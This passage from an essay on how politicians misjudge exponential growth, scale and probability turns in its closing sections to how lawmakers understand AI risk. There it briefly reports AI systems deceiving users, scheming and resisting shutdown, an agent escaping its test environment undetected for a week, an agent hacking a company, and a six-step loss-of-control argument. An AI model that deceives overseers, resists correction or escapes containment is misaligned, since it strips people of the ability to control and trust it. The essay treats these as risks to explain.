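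The misperception of exponential growth does not seem to come from general trouble with reading graphs. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends on a chart. The participants extended straight lines accurately and with little bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that people with advanced mathematical training also misjudge exponential growth.

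The pandemic allowed researchers to study how people misjudge exponential growth when the threat is real. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans in March 2020 to guess the number of cases on each of the previous five days. People guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average. In another experiment, everyone was told the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days. Some people then forecast the total 15 days ahead in one go, while others worked it out in three-day steps. Those who used steps gave final forecasts 173% higher and were more willing to support social distancing. This is encouraging for anyone briefing politicians, but the virus was already spreading around these people,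 and a growth curve for AI might affect people less.

Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people judged exponential growth much more accurately when it was presented as falling numbers instead of rising ones. So a briefer might do better to say that the cost of a task halves every six months than that the amount of work a pound buys doubles in that time.

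People also underestimate how much they would gain by slowing exponential growth. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and a policy lengthens its doubling time from six months to twelve. After three years it would be 8 instead of 64, a difference of 56. Someone who assumes linear growth would expect 4 instead of 7, a difference of 3. In the experiments reported in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, most people estimated a benefit even smaller than the difference between their own two forecasts. A legislator who reasons this way would see little point in slowing AI development early on.

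All this pushes towards complacency if the growth continues. But real growth usually levels off, as an epidemic does when it runs out of people to infect, so it is reasonable to expect that. AI progress might level off too, if developers ran short of chips or electricity. A policymaker who has learned to expect continued doubling could then be too alarmed.

### Very large numbers

Scope neglect means responding about equally to harms of very different sizes. In the best-known demonstration, which Yudkowsky retells, three groups said how much extra tax they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

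*Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997) gives reasons to be careful with this result. The bird study's researchers recruited participants in Atlanta shopping malls and left them to fill in the questionnaire alone. They also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population, so a shopper who paid attention to the percentages would have seen three small numbers. Exxon sponsored the study, and oil companies had an interest in discrediting surveys that put a price on environmental damage. Carson also had an interest, because he carried out such surveys. He listed over 30 studies in which people offered significantly more for a larger benefit. Yudkowsky repeats the claim that Toronto residents would pay only a little more to clean up every lake in Ontario than to clean up those in one small part of it, but Carson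 read the amounts off the original graph and found a difference of about 50%.

People notice the size of a harm, but their response is far from proportional to it. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) analysed what people would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway. Only the smallest and largest spills produced clearly different answers, at 1,086 and 1,869 Norwegian kroner. The two economists collected 13 explanations for such weak responses from earlier research, several of which involve no mistake. For example, people may doubt that a very ambitious programme would deliver what it promises. A legislator who votes against a bill to prevent extinction may likewise understand the size of the harm but doubt that the bill would prevent it.

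The same thing happens with human lives. In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* (2026), 25 people decided how much hypothetical money to spend, up to £100,000, on saving groups of different sizes. They spent about £13,000 to save one person in their own country and about £23,000, or £721 per person, to save 32. That is less than twice the money for 32 times as many lives. Very few people had reached the spending limit at that group size, so the limit can't explain the result. The sample was tiny, however.

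How someone presents the numbers seems to affect whether people take scale into account. Chung (2025), in *Can Virtual Reality Enhance Scope Sensitivity?*, found that a high-quality video was enough to make the amount people offered to conserve the Amazon rainforest vary with the scale of conservation. Emotion can have the opposite effect. *Frozen by stress* describes an experiment in which people who saw pandas presented emotionally offered about as much to save one as to save four.

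The bias matters a good deal for Don Beyer's argument that odds of one in a thousand are too high to ignore. At those odds, extinction has an expected loss of 8 million lives, while a disaster that kills 10 million people has an expected loss of 10,000. An official who feels roughly as bad about one as the other misses an 800-fold difference. But someone who finds extinction so terrible that he ignores its probability makes the opposite mistake. If the true chance is one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, and a government could save more people by spending its money on something else.

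Eight million also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether people take those future generations into account. They asked British participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most people ranked them in that order. Of those, only 23% thought the difference between 80% and everybody dying was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying. Among Americans it was 19%. The figures rose to 50% and 39% when the researchers asked people to think about the long-term consequences, and to 77% and 67% when they described a wonderful future for the survivors.

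The majority were thinking about the people alive today, and their arithmetic was correct, because more people die in going from nobody to 80% than from 80% to everybody. Philosophers disagree about whether that is the right approach, but the answers changed so much after a short reminder that many people had probably not considered the future at all. A policymaker who has not considered the future would see extinction as somewhat worse than a terrible pandemic, and would have less reason to treat it as a special case.

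Coleman and colleagues found that people's priorities depended heavily on what they were comparing. Asked about extinction alone, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments. But another group that ranked it against seven other issues placed it sixth, behind issues including homelessness and law and order. The median American said the chance of extinction this century would have to be 30% for it to become the top priority, which is an expected loss of 2.4 billion lives.

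Coleman and colleagues then gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, the general form of expected loss. Most of them learned it, but the trained group gave extinction no higher priority than an untrained group did. Their median estimate of its probability was also lower, at 5% against 12%. Something other than ignorance of the arithmetic seems to keep people from ranking extinction first. They may care more about people who are suffering now, or doubt that anyone knows how to lower the risk. Explaining expected loss may therefore not be enough to persuade someone who is sceptical of a warning about AI.

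### Optimism and control

People tend to think they are less likely than their peers to get cancer, get divorced or have a car accident. The 2018 list relies on two reviews that pooled many studies of this optimism bias. Some of these people are right, because when a few reckless drivers have most of the accidents, most people's risk is below average. Extinction would kill everyone, so a politician could not expect to be spared. But the bias could still lead the head of a company to think that only rivals' systems are dangerous, or a minister to think that only other countries' systems are.

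Optimism about deadlines may matter more. Yudkowsky describes a study of psychology students who predicted when they would finish their theses. They took 55 days on average, 22 days longer than they expected and a week longer than their own worst-case forecast. An official who expects safety research or a new regulator to be ready before superintelligence arrives may be making the same error. A developer who expects to build a superintelligence in two years may be making it too, in which case the danger is further off than he says. Davies and Roy-Stang found the evidence on optimism in general too mixed to draw any conclusion. People can also be pessimistic, and how far they lean either way varies a great deal.

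The illusion of control is the belief that one has more influence over events than one really has, as when a gambler throws the dice hard to get a six. The evidence includes a 1996 analysis of 53 experiments, although pooled results like this can exaggerate an effect if journals rejected studies that found nothing. According to Davies and Roy-Stang, people show the illusion even where chance alone decides the outcome, and it seems to get worse under stress and competition. Governments and companies racing to build AI face both stress and competition.

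This bias encourages complacency about loss of control. A policymaker may assume that somebody can always switch the machine off. President Trump's remark that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president could be an example, or it could be ordinary political talk. Familiarity may add to the complacency. The 2018 list cites an analysis of 208 experiments in which people came to like things simply because they had encountered them before. A minister who uses a chatbot every day might come to trust it for the same reason.

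### Waiting for someone else to move

A person can judge a danger correctly and still do nothing because nobody else is doing anything. In the 1960s, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep under the door of a room where people were waiting. As Yudkowsky recounts, 75% of those who were alone reported it. When three people waited together, someone reported it only 38% of the time. If each of the three had behaved as people did alone, at least one would have reported it 98% of the time. When two of the three were actors who ignored the smoke, the real participant reported it only 10% of the time. In another experiment, a student who seemed to be having an epileptic fit got help 85% of the time when there was one bystander and 31% of the time when there were five.

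Psychologists give two reasons for this bystander effect. Each person leaves it to the others to act, and each sees that the others look calm and concludes that nothing is wrong. A member of Congress who was privately worried about AI in early 2026 could have drawn the same conclusion because her colleagues never mentioned extinction, and her own silence could have reassured them.

Unlike strangers in a waiting room, though, legislators talk to each other for months, and their committees exist to decide who is responsible for a problem. Legislators can also alarm one another. Dozens of members called for action within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation, and some of them may have done so because others already had. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest a survey of whether people who see an AI risk hold back because they think others are doing nothing, but they report no results.

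Yudkowsky notes that the bystander effect shrinks or disappears when people believe the victim depends on them in particular. The usual advice to someone who collapses in a crowd is to point at one person and ask them for help. A campaigner could try the same with a legislator by asking her to propose a specific amendment that nobody else has agreed to sponsor.

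## Do politicians reason about uncertainty worse than other people, and does training help?

A few researchers have given politicians and other people the same reasoning problems. British MPs did better than the public at simple probability, but when choosing between policies, politicians in several countries were about as prone to mistakes as ordinary citizens, and sometimes more so. Training reduces some mistakes, though nearly all the evidence comes from people who have never held office.

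### Two coins

In the winter of 2021–22, the Royal Statistical Society had a polling company ask 101 British MPs for the chance of getting two heads from two tosses of a fair coin. The answer is 25%, because each toss has a 50% chance of heads and doesn't affect the other. According to the society's *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of MPs*, 52% got it right and 32% answered 50%. When a different company asked 97 MPs almost the same question in 2011, 40% got it right and 45% answered 50%.

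Anthony Masters, in *Behind the numbers*, calculated the sampling error, the uncertainty from surveying roughly 100 MPs instead of all 650. The true share who knew the answer was plausibly between 30% and 51% in 2011, and between 41% and 61% in the later survey. The change could be anything from a fall of 1 percentage point to a rise of 24. MPs probably improved, but they answered an interviewer face to face in 2011 and answered online ten years later, when they could have asked an assistant.

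The public did much worse. Masters reports that of 2,001 British adults who answered the same question online in December 2021, 25% got it right and 40% said 50%. Sampling error could move the 25% by only about two points either way, so it cannot explain the gap. MPs also did better on averages. Nearly two-thirds could give the mean of five dice rolls, and nearly two-thirds could give the most common roll, compared with about a quarter of the public.

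However, MPs' advantage may come from schooling rather than politics, since they are more likely than other adults to have a university degree and the society did not compare them with other graduates. Among MPs who entered Parliament between 2001 and 2009, 68% answered the coin question correctly, compared with 38% of those elected in 2019. But these groups are small, and the earlier group may have known more probability before they were elected.

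Even so, about half of MPs failed a question about the chance of tossing two heads, which takes one multiplication. Multiplying in the same way shows that a six-step story about an AI takeover has only a 26% chance of coming true when every step has an 80% chance. An MP who thinks two heads are as likely as one will probably not notice how quickly the odds fall with each added step.

### A positive test

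The society also asked MPs how likely you are to have a virus if you test positive, given that one in 1,000 people without the virus tests positive. They could choose 99.9%, 99%, 1%, 0.01%, "not enough information to know" or "don't know". Only 16% of MPs correctly said that there was not enough information, as did 15% of the public. Picking one of the six options at random would have been right 17% of the time.

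Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows what is missing:

P(infected, given a positive test) = (prevalence × detection rate) ÷ (prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

Prevalence, the base rate here, is the share of people who have the virus. The detection rate is the share of infected people the test catches. The question included neither figure. Suppose the test catches 80% of infections and 100,000 people take it.

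| | If 1 in 1,000 people is infected | If 1 in 50 people is infected |
|---|---|---|
| Infected people | 100 | 2,000 |
| Infected people who test positive | 80 | 1,600 |
| Uninfected people who test positive | about 100 | 98 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 44% | 94% |

So a positive result from the same test, with the same false-positive rate, is probably wrong in one town and almost certainly right in another. People who answer 99.9% have confused the chance that a healthy person tests positive with the chance that a person who tests positive is healthy.

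The question was a little unfair, because an MP who was thinking of the pandemic and assumed that one person in 15 was infected would have calculated 98%, which is close to an answer that the society marked wrong. But few people do this calculation in their heads, so it seems more likely that most MPs overlooked the base rate.

A warning from an expert resembles a positive test. How much it should worry a minister depends on how common such dangers are, how often experts warn when the danger is real, and how often they warn when there is none. A minister who knows only that an expert seldom raises false alarms is in the same position as the MPs. Warnings of AI catastrophe are harder to judge because nobody can look up the base rate.

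### Choosing between policies

Politicians spend more time making choices than calculating. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave the same four choices to serving politicians and citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. They interviewed the politicians in 2014 and 2015 and surveyed the citizens online. The full results are in the study's *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*. The ranges in brackets show the sampling error.

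| Experiment | Participants | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing: share choosing a gamble with lives | 154 politicians, 1,557 citizens | 41% when told of lives saved, 80% when told of deaths | 36% and 71% |
| Sunk costs: share extending a disappointing programme | 382 and 4,415 | 84% (80–87%) | 71% (70–72%) |
| Status quo: share choosing the existing plan | 377 and 4,375 | 67% (63–72%) | 64% (63–66%) |
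| Time: sum for which they would wait two years instead of taking $10 million sooner | 211 and 1,538 | $14.3m (13.9–14.7) | $14.6m (14.4–14.8) |

In the framing experiment, a new disease threatened to kill 600 people. Some participants chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Others chose between 400 certain deaths and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would die. Both groups faced the same two options, each of which leads to 400 deaths on average. People can reasonably prefer the certain result or the gamble, depending on their appetite for risk, but that preference shouldn't change when the same outcomes are described as deaths instead of lives saved. The wording shifted politicians' choices by 39 percentage points and citizens' by 35, which is no real difference given the small number of politicians. Someone briefing a legislator on a dangerous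 technology could therefore get a different answer by describing how many people a law would save instead of how many would die without it.

Sheffer and Loewen (2019) gave the same problem to 139 members of parliament in Germany. In *Electoral Confidence, Overconfidence, and Risky Behavior*, they argue that politicians who overestimate their chances of re-election are more willing to take risks. If so, politicians' optimism about their own careers could influence decisions that affect everyone else.

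The largest gap between politicians and citizens appeared in the experiment on sunk costs, which are past spending that can't be recovered. In the scenario, a government had put $500 million into loans for small businesses and expected to get it all back, but it was short by either $50 million or $200 million. The department responsible asked for another $100 million and forecast that this would recover both the shortfall and the new money. Politicians voted for the extra funding more often than citizens in all three countries.

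Sheffer and colleagues treat this as the sunk-cost fallacy, but the experiment does not quite establish that. Anyone who believed the department's forecast should have voted yes, because it promised a profit on the new money. The fallacy would be to vote yes because of the money already lost, and in that case a larger loss should have increased support. Instead, 81% of politicians voted yes after the $200 million shortfall, compared with 86% after the $50 million one, and the difference was not significant among either politicians or citizens. The larger shortfall also gave people more reason to distrust the department, which may have hidden the fallacy. Politicians are clearly more willing than citizens to continue a failing programme, but perhaps because they have more faith in officials' forecasts.

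Political philosophy explains little of why politicians supported the loans more often than citizens did. Politicians who favoured government intervention in the economy supported the loans 87% of the time. Those who opposed intervention supported them 81% of the time, still more often than the average citizen.

In the experiment on status quo bias, politicians and citizens chose between an economic plan with 3% growth and a 3% deficit and one with 5% growth and a 5% deficit. The researchers varied which plan they described as the existing one. If the label had no effect, about the same share of people would choose the 3% plan in both versions. Instead, 69% of politicians chose it when it was the existing plan and only 34% when it was the alternative. Among citizens, the figures were 68% and 40%.

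Politicians were three points more attached to the status quo than citizens overall. The published summary reports this as a difference between the two groups, but it could be due to chance. It came mainly from Canada, where 76% of politicians and 60% of citizens kept the existing plan. In Belgium, politicians were one point less attached to the status quo than citizens. The Canadian sample also underrepresented the governing Conservatives, who held 54% of the seats in the House of Commons but made up 22% of the Canadian politicians in that round of interviews.

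In the last experiment, participants could take $10 million to build a community centre within six months or wait two years for a larger sum, which rose in steps from $11 million to $25 million. On average, politicians were willing to wait once the sum reached about $14.3 million. This amounts to demanding a return of roughly 27% a year, which is very impatient, but citizens demanded slightly more. Mentioning an election raised the politicians' average by about $0.6 million, a difference that could be due to chance.

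The politicians were also more consistent. Half of the citizens who completed the task gave contradictory answers, compared with 30% of politicians. For example, some agreed to wait for $14 million but not for $17 million. Sheffer and colleagues left these answers out of the averages. The interviewer's presence may have made the politicians more careful than the citizens, who filled in a form at home.

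These results give little support to the idea that politicians are unusually short-sighted people. If they neglect distant dangers more than their voters would, the job is the more likely explanation. But reminders of the job had little effect in the loans experiment, where some participants read that an election was a month away and that reporters wanted to know how they would vote. Among politicians, 81% of those who read this were willing to extend the programme, compared with 86% of those who did not, a difference again within the sampling error.

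### Dutch politicians and students

Comparing politicians with students is a harder test than comparing them with the public, because students are well educated and used to puzzles. Vis and Stolwijk's *In 'A League of Their Own?'* compared 211 elected councillors from the larger Dutch municipalities with 260 students at three Dutch universities.

They began with a Dutch version of the Linda problem. Participants ranked three statements about a woman by how likely they were: that she worked at a bank, that she was a feminist, and that she was both. Of the 186 councillors who answered, 72% ranked "both" above at least one of the others, although it can't be more likely than either. Students made this mistake slightly more often.

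That result is less damning when compared with guessing. Only two of the six ways to rank three statements put "both" last, so a councillor who ranked them at random would make the error 67% of the time. Exactly half of the councillors ranked "feminist bank employee" above "bank employee", which is also what guessing would produce and is far below the 85% or more in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. Some councillors may have been confused by the task rather than misled by the stereotype.

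Vis and Stolwijk also asked some participants how likely an earthquake was in the province of Groningen in the coming year, and others how likely a natural disaster was anywhere in the eastern half of the country, which includes Groningen. Councillors and students both rated the earthquake as more likely. This may be the same error, but gas extraction causes Groningen's earthquakes, so participants may not have counted them as natural disasters. In a third test, neither group made the error of thinking a town was more likely to make the headlines because of a terrorist attack than for any reason at all.

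Councillors did worse than students on a test of scope neglect. Some participants read that 23 people were causing a nuisance in the town, and others read that 53 people were. Students rated the larger group as a slightly bigger problem and budgeted more money for it. Councillors rated the two problems as about equally important, at 4.9 and 4.8 out of 6, and gave them about the same budget. When asked directly, though, they agreed that the budgets should differ.

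Councillors set budgets all the time, so experience evidently did not protect them. Vis and Stolwijk suggest that it may even have hurt, because councillors answered a routine question quickly while students had to stop and think. But the councillors may instead have been using local knowledge. They were thinking of their own towns, where they may have known that one extra warden could deal with 53 troublemakers as easily as with 23, while the students had to imagine a town they did not represent. Moreover, the effect of scale on the students was small.

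The way a choice was presented swayed councillors less than students. Describing a gamble over money in terms of losses instead of gains raised the share of students who took it by 33 percentage points, but the share of councillors by only 17. This differs from Sheffer and colleagues' finding on life-and-death choices, perhaps because students are more easily swayed than the general public.

Dutch national politicians showed the same moderate advantage. Linde and Vis (2016), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, had members of parliament choose between gambles, some for real money. They compared the MPs' choices with expected utility theory, which requires people to weigh each outcome by its probability and ignore how it is described. The MPs departed from the theory in the usual directions but somewhat less than other people. In an older experiment, *How politicians make decisions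 under risk*, politicians also broke the theory's rules but appeared more rational than students.

People tend to treat a very small chance as larger than it is, and a near-certainty as less certain. According to Vis and Stolwijk, the Dutch MPs did this less than the students did, which is some evidence against the claim that politicians cannot handle small probabilities. But the experimenters had told participants the odds. A legislator who hears a warning about AI needs a different skill, because she has to work out the odds herself or choose between experts who disagree about them.

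Politicians may also respond differently to a danger because their tolerance for risk is different. Heß, von Scheve and colleagues (2013), in *Members of German Federal Parliament More Risk-Loving Than General Population*, found that in late 2011 members of the German parliament described themselves as far more willing to take risks than average people, and more willing than even the self-employed. This makes sense, since a cautious person is unlikely to stake a career on an election. Such a politician could accept a 2% chance of disaster that would appal voters, even if he had judged the probability correctly.

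### How officials respond to new evidence

A politician's first guess about a danger matters less if she revises it sensibly when evidence arrives. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested how well 400 people do this, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government officials, such as programme managers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were researchers or aid agency staff. These are the people who brief politicians, though none was there as an elected politician.

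Participants guessed how much a programme, such as one that pays poor families, would raise school enrolment. They assigned probabilities to a range of possible results, saw the results of two imaginary studies, and then guessed again. The researchers made one study's result better or worse than the participant expected and varied how precise the studies appeared to be.

Bayes' rule gives a standard for the second guess. When the uncertainty follows the familiar bell curve, the revised estimate is

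new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

where k is the variance of the old estimate divided by the sum of that variance and the study's variance. Variance measures uncertainty, so k is large when the study is precise and small when it is vague. Suppose an official expects enrolment to rise by 2 points, with a variance of 1, and a study finds a rise of 4 points. If the study's variance is also 1, then k is 1/2 and the official should now expect 3 points. If its variance is 4, then k is 1/5 and she should expect only 2.4.

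Participants gave imprecise studies nearly as much weight as precise ones. They also changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. Vivalt and Coville calculated that these two biases could lead someone to expect almost 10% more from a programme than Bayes' rule would justify. Participants were also overconfident, and their 95% confidence ranges were 31% narrower than they should have been.

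Officials initially expected larger benefits than researchers did and were more certain of them, although they said they knew less about the programmes. But Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in how officials and researchers revised their beliefs. If that holds for AI, an official may play down a danger because of what she has already read or heard, rather than because she handles new evidence worse than a scientist would. This is a large extrapolation, since the participants were judging school programmes and had volunteered for workshops on evidence.

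They did better when the researchers described a study by the number of people in it instead of by a margin of error, though both carried the same information. Anyone who writes briefings can easily make this change. How sensibly people revise their beliefs also depends on how welcome the evidence is, and Danish politicians have proved no better than other people at reading figures that clash with their politics.

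### Does training help?

The best evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock ran with American intelligence funding between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers, mostly graduates with an interest in world affairs, estimated the chances of events such as a leader losing office by a certain date. The researchers randomly chose some volunteers to spend less than an hour learning to start from base rates, average several estimates and watch for common biases.

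The tournaments scored forecasts by how far they were from what happened, so lower scores were better. In its simplest form, the score is the square of that distance. A forecaster who gave 70% to an event that then happened would score 0.3², or 0.09, and one who gave it 40% would score 0.6², or 0.36. The trained forecasters beat the untrained by between 6% and 11% in each of the four years, which would lower an average score of 0.20 to between 0.178 and 0.188. That gain is modest, but large for an hour's work. Each year's forecasting went on for months, so the benefit evidently did not fade right away.

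Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested whether a single training session could reduce six biases that matter to intelligence analysts. These included confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks, and the reliance on stereotypes that misleads people about Linda. Participants either played a computer game that gave them practice and feedback or watched an instructional video. The game reduced bias by at least 32% immediately afterwards, and the video by at least 19%. Two months or more later, the reductions were still at least 24% for the game and 19% for the video. Participants also improved on kinds of problem that the training had not covered.

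Scope neglect, status quo bias and the misjudgement of exponential growth were not among the six, so this training might not help a legislator with the errors most relevant to a fast-growing danger. In the tournaments, forecasters could practise on questions and soon learn the answers, but a politician who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe will get no such feedback until it is too late to be useful.

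None of these participants was chosen for being a politician. Trials with policymakers are more relevant, although they involved officials, not legislators. Vivalt and Coville cite trials in which researchers taught officials econometrics, the statistics that economists use to separate cause from coincidence, or gave aid agency staff tools for weighing evidence. In other trials, participants discussed the evidence together or saw the combined result of several studies. All of these trials had some success in helping people revise their beliefs.

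Getting politicians to attend training may be harder than designing it, though some evidence suggests that they want better information. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with a national confederation of Brazilian municipalities and measured how much local policymakers would pay to learn research findings. In a second experiment, the researchers told mayors that reminder letters help collect taxes and gave them a letter to copy. Vivalt and Coville read the two experiments as evidence that policymakers value research and act on it. But a legislator who studies probability would wait much longer for any reward than a mayor who copies a letter and collects more tax almost at once.

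Better reasoning might not make politicians more worried. When Coleman and colleagues taught members of the public about expected value, the participants did not give extinction a higher priority. Training should make a politician's estimate of the danger more accurate, which would leave her less concerned if she had been overestimating it.

### Worse than whom?

Politicians can be better than the public at arithmetic and still show the same biases when making decisions, or stronger ones, as in the loans experiment. Whether they count as bad at reasoning therefore depends partly on the task and partly on whom they are compared with.

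The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 162 comparisons from experiments run on both elites and the public. His elites included military officers and civil servants as well as politicians. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) recount in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* that the two groups responded significantly differently in 39 of the comparisons. With 162 comparisons, about eight would look significant by chance. After Kertzer corrected for this, 19 differences remained significant, or 12% of the comparisons.

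Guntermann and Lenz confirmed his figures but questioned how much could be concluded from them. They set aside 23 comparisons that were not political or did not test a real difference in treatment. In the remaining 139, the experiment significantly affected the public in only 28 cases and elites in only 30. When a change of wording affects neither group, their responses look similar even if they reason differently. In 19 of the 30 cases where elites did respond, their response differed significantly from the public's. That figure probably exaggerates the gap, because selecting experiments with a strong effect on elites also selects those where elites differ from the public by chance. The safest conclusion is that no large, general difference has been found, and that many of the experiments were too weak to detect one.

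Kertzer did find that elites and the public often hold different opinions. Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) quotes his view that many of these gaps come from "basic compositional differences" and not from expertise. Elites tend to be older and better educated than the public, and more of them are men. Some of what looks like a politician's way of thinking may therefore just be how well-educated people in their fifties think.

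For AI, it would be more telling to compare policymakers with the researchers who warn them. If policymakers discount the danger because they reason badly, they should reason worse than those researchers. Vivalt and Coville found that researchers had much the same biases as officials, but those researchers studied poverty. None of the experiments described here tested AI researchers or used a warning about AI. Such an experiment would be easy to run. Half of a group of legislators could read that an AI system has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other half could read that the chance is one in ten thousand. AI researchers and members of the public would be split between the same two versions. If only the legislators gave both dangers the same priority, that would be good evidence that they handle such warnings worse than other people.

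## What do lawmakers know about AI, and does explaining it change their minds?

A legislator can reason well about probability and still dismiss a warning because she misunderstands how AI works. If missing facts are the obstacle, supplying them should change some lawmakers' minds.

The most detailed reports of what lawmakers know about AI come from García Martínez, a campaigner for ControlAI who briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Roughly equal numbers came from the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Judging from conversation rather than a test, she estimated that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, which usually meant they had occasionally asked ChatGPT for help with something like a speech. Their staff knew slightly more.

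Parliamentarians have little help in learning more about AI. MPs' three to five staff are busy with constituents, and some members of the Lords have no staff at all. Several people told García Martínez that technology companies often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and that they were glad to hear about the risks for once. Ministers also hear a great deal from companies. Two members of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI, counted ministers' declared meetings about AI between October 2024 and December 2025. At the department responsible for technology, they found that industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI company DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while everyone outside industry had 28 between them. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, but ministers who start out knowing little about AI will probably learn most of what they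 know about it from companies that sell it.

American offices had similar gaps. According to an advocate in Washington quoted by García Martínez, a member of Congress they met in February 2025 did not know that people can't simply read what goes on inside a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Two months later, the director of a district office asked the advocate for material explaining what a data centre is. The advocate chose these stories to argue for more lobbying, and members of Congress have heard much more about AI since. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on Representative Min's website, members at the House roundtable in April 2026 raised quite specific worries. One asked about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, and another about AI-made pornography of real people. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican,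 feared that a military AI might decide that using lethal force was immoral and stop American forces from doing so. A machine overriding the people in charge of it is close to what researchers mean by loss of control.

### Four beliefs that get in the way

García Martínez kept meeting the same few beliefs, each of which blocks a different step in the argument that AI is dangerous. Parliamentarians tended to assume that engineers write an AI system's behaviour line by line. They were very surprised to learn that when a system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer has programmed it to. Someone who believes engineers write the behaviour will see deception as a bug or sabotage, which the company could fix by deleting a line of code or sacking whoever wrote it. Senator Blumenthal seemed to hold the same belief in 2023. García Martínez replies with the slogan that AI is "grown,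 not built". Developers train a system on data, so there is no faulty line of code to find.

A system can deceive people without being conscious or evil, though some people assume otherwise. A poker program bluffs because bluffing wins money, although it has no feelings or grudges. A more general system could mislead its developers in the same way. García Martínez shows lawmakers a 2024 study by the research group Apollo Research, which found that leading models were capable of this kind of scheming. The study doesn't establish how often they would scheme in ordinary use.

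The parliamentarian expected a company's board to stop any dangerous project. García Martínez responds by asking whether boards always work perfectly. This is a weak reply, because a board that sometimes fails could still stop nearly every project that might ruin its company. A stronger reply is that the board may not know about the danger. When an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment in July 2026, it was reportedly loose for a week before OpenAI realised (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). A board may also knowingly continue a risky project if it expects a rival to do the same work anyway.

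Other people judge future AI systems by a chatbot that disappointed them. One staff member told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones". She found this view, an example of the availability heuristic, fairly common in 2025. She tries to give people other examples by describing real cases of worrying AI behaviour, and jokes that a robot doing a backflip is more convincing than a polished pitch. Events have since provided more examples, and by 2026 a parliamentary aide could read about an AI agent that had hacked a company.

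Some people understand the warning but doubt that anyone can do much about it, and explaining how neural networks work will not change that. García Martínez met people who asked how governments could manage something as powerful as advanced AI when they had not even managed to get videos of suicides off the internet. She tells them that this is a reason to act before companies release the technology.

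A lawmaker can also accept all four corrections and still think catastrophe is unlikely. Someone who learns that deception could arise by accident, without anyone programming it, can still doubt that a deceptive system could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

### Inferential distance

Each of these corrections is easy to understand alone. The difficulty is that a listener may need all of them before the conclusion makes sense. Inferential distance is the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and the conclusion a speaker wants her to reach. The argument that people could lose control of AI has about six:

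1. Developers train AI systems instead of writing their behaviour.
2. Nobody can reliably read what a trained system has learned to pursue.
3. A system may therefore pursue something its developers did not intend.
4. Such a system has a reason to hide this and to resist correction, even if it has no feelings.
5. Companies are trying to build systems that act by themselves and surpass people.
6. People might be unable to correct a system like that.

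An AI researcher who accepts the first four steps has two left to consider, while an MP who has only used ChatGPT for speeches may have all six. The claim that AI could escape our control may sound like science fiction to the MP, while the researcher sees it as debatable.

Yudkowsky argued in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007) that explainers usually go one step back when they need to go back two or more. He thought the habit came from prehistory, when people lived in small bands and shared nearly all their background knowledge. Someone who found an oasis had to tell the others where it was, but did not have to explain why they needed water. He thought that anyone who made a claim without obvious support then was probably lying or foolish, and that listeners still react as if this were true. He offered no experiment to support this history, but his advice to start from what the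 audience already accepts does not depend on it.

García Martínez follows the advice by avoiding terms such as "frontier systems" and explaining how developers make AI before she mentions scheming. She also keeps the argument short, because politicians who sign something must be able to explain it to constituents and colleagues in their own words.

But her most effective technique avoids most of the explaining. If she tells a parliamentarian that AI could cause extinction, he asks how, and she has to start explaining. So she begins with the 2023 extinction statement and its list of signatories. Parliamentarians read the names, sometimes remarking that even Bill Gates is there, and then want to know what has worried these people. This is a reasonable way to get a hearing, but it makes the results harder to interpret, because a lawmaker who supports the campaign afterward may have learned how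 AI works or only which famous people are afraid of it.

The idea of inferential distance can also lead explainers to treat every refusal as a sign that the listener needs another step explained. But any step can be wrong, and a lawmaker who accepts every step but the last may have found the argument's weakest point.

### How many signed

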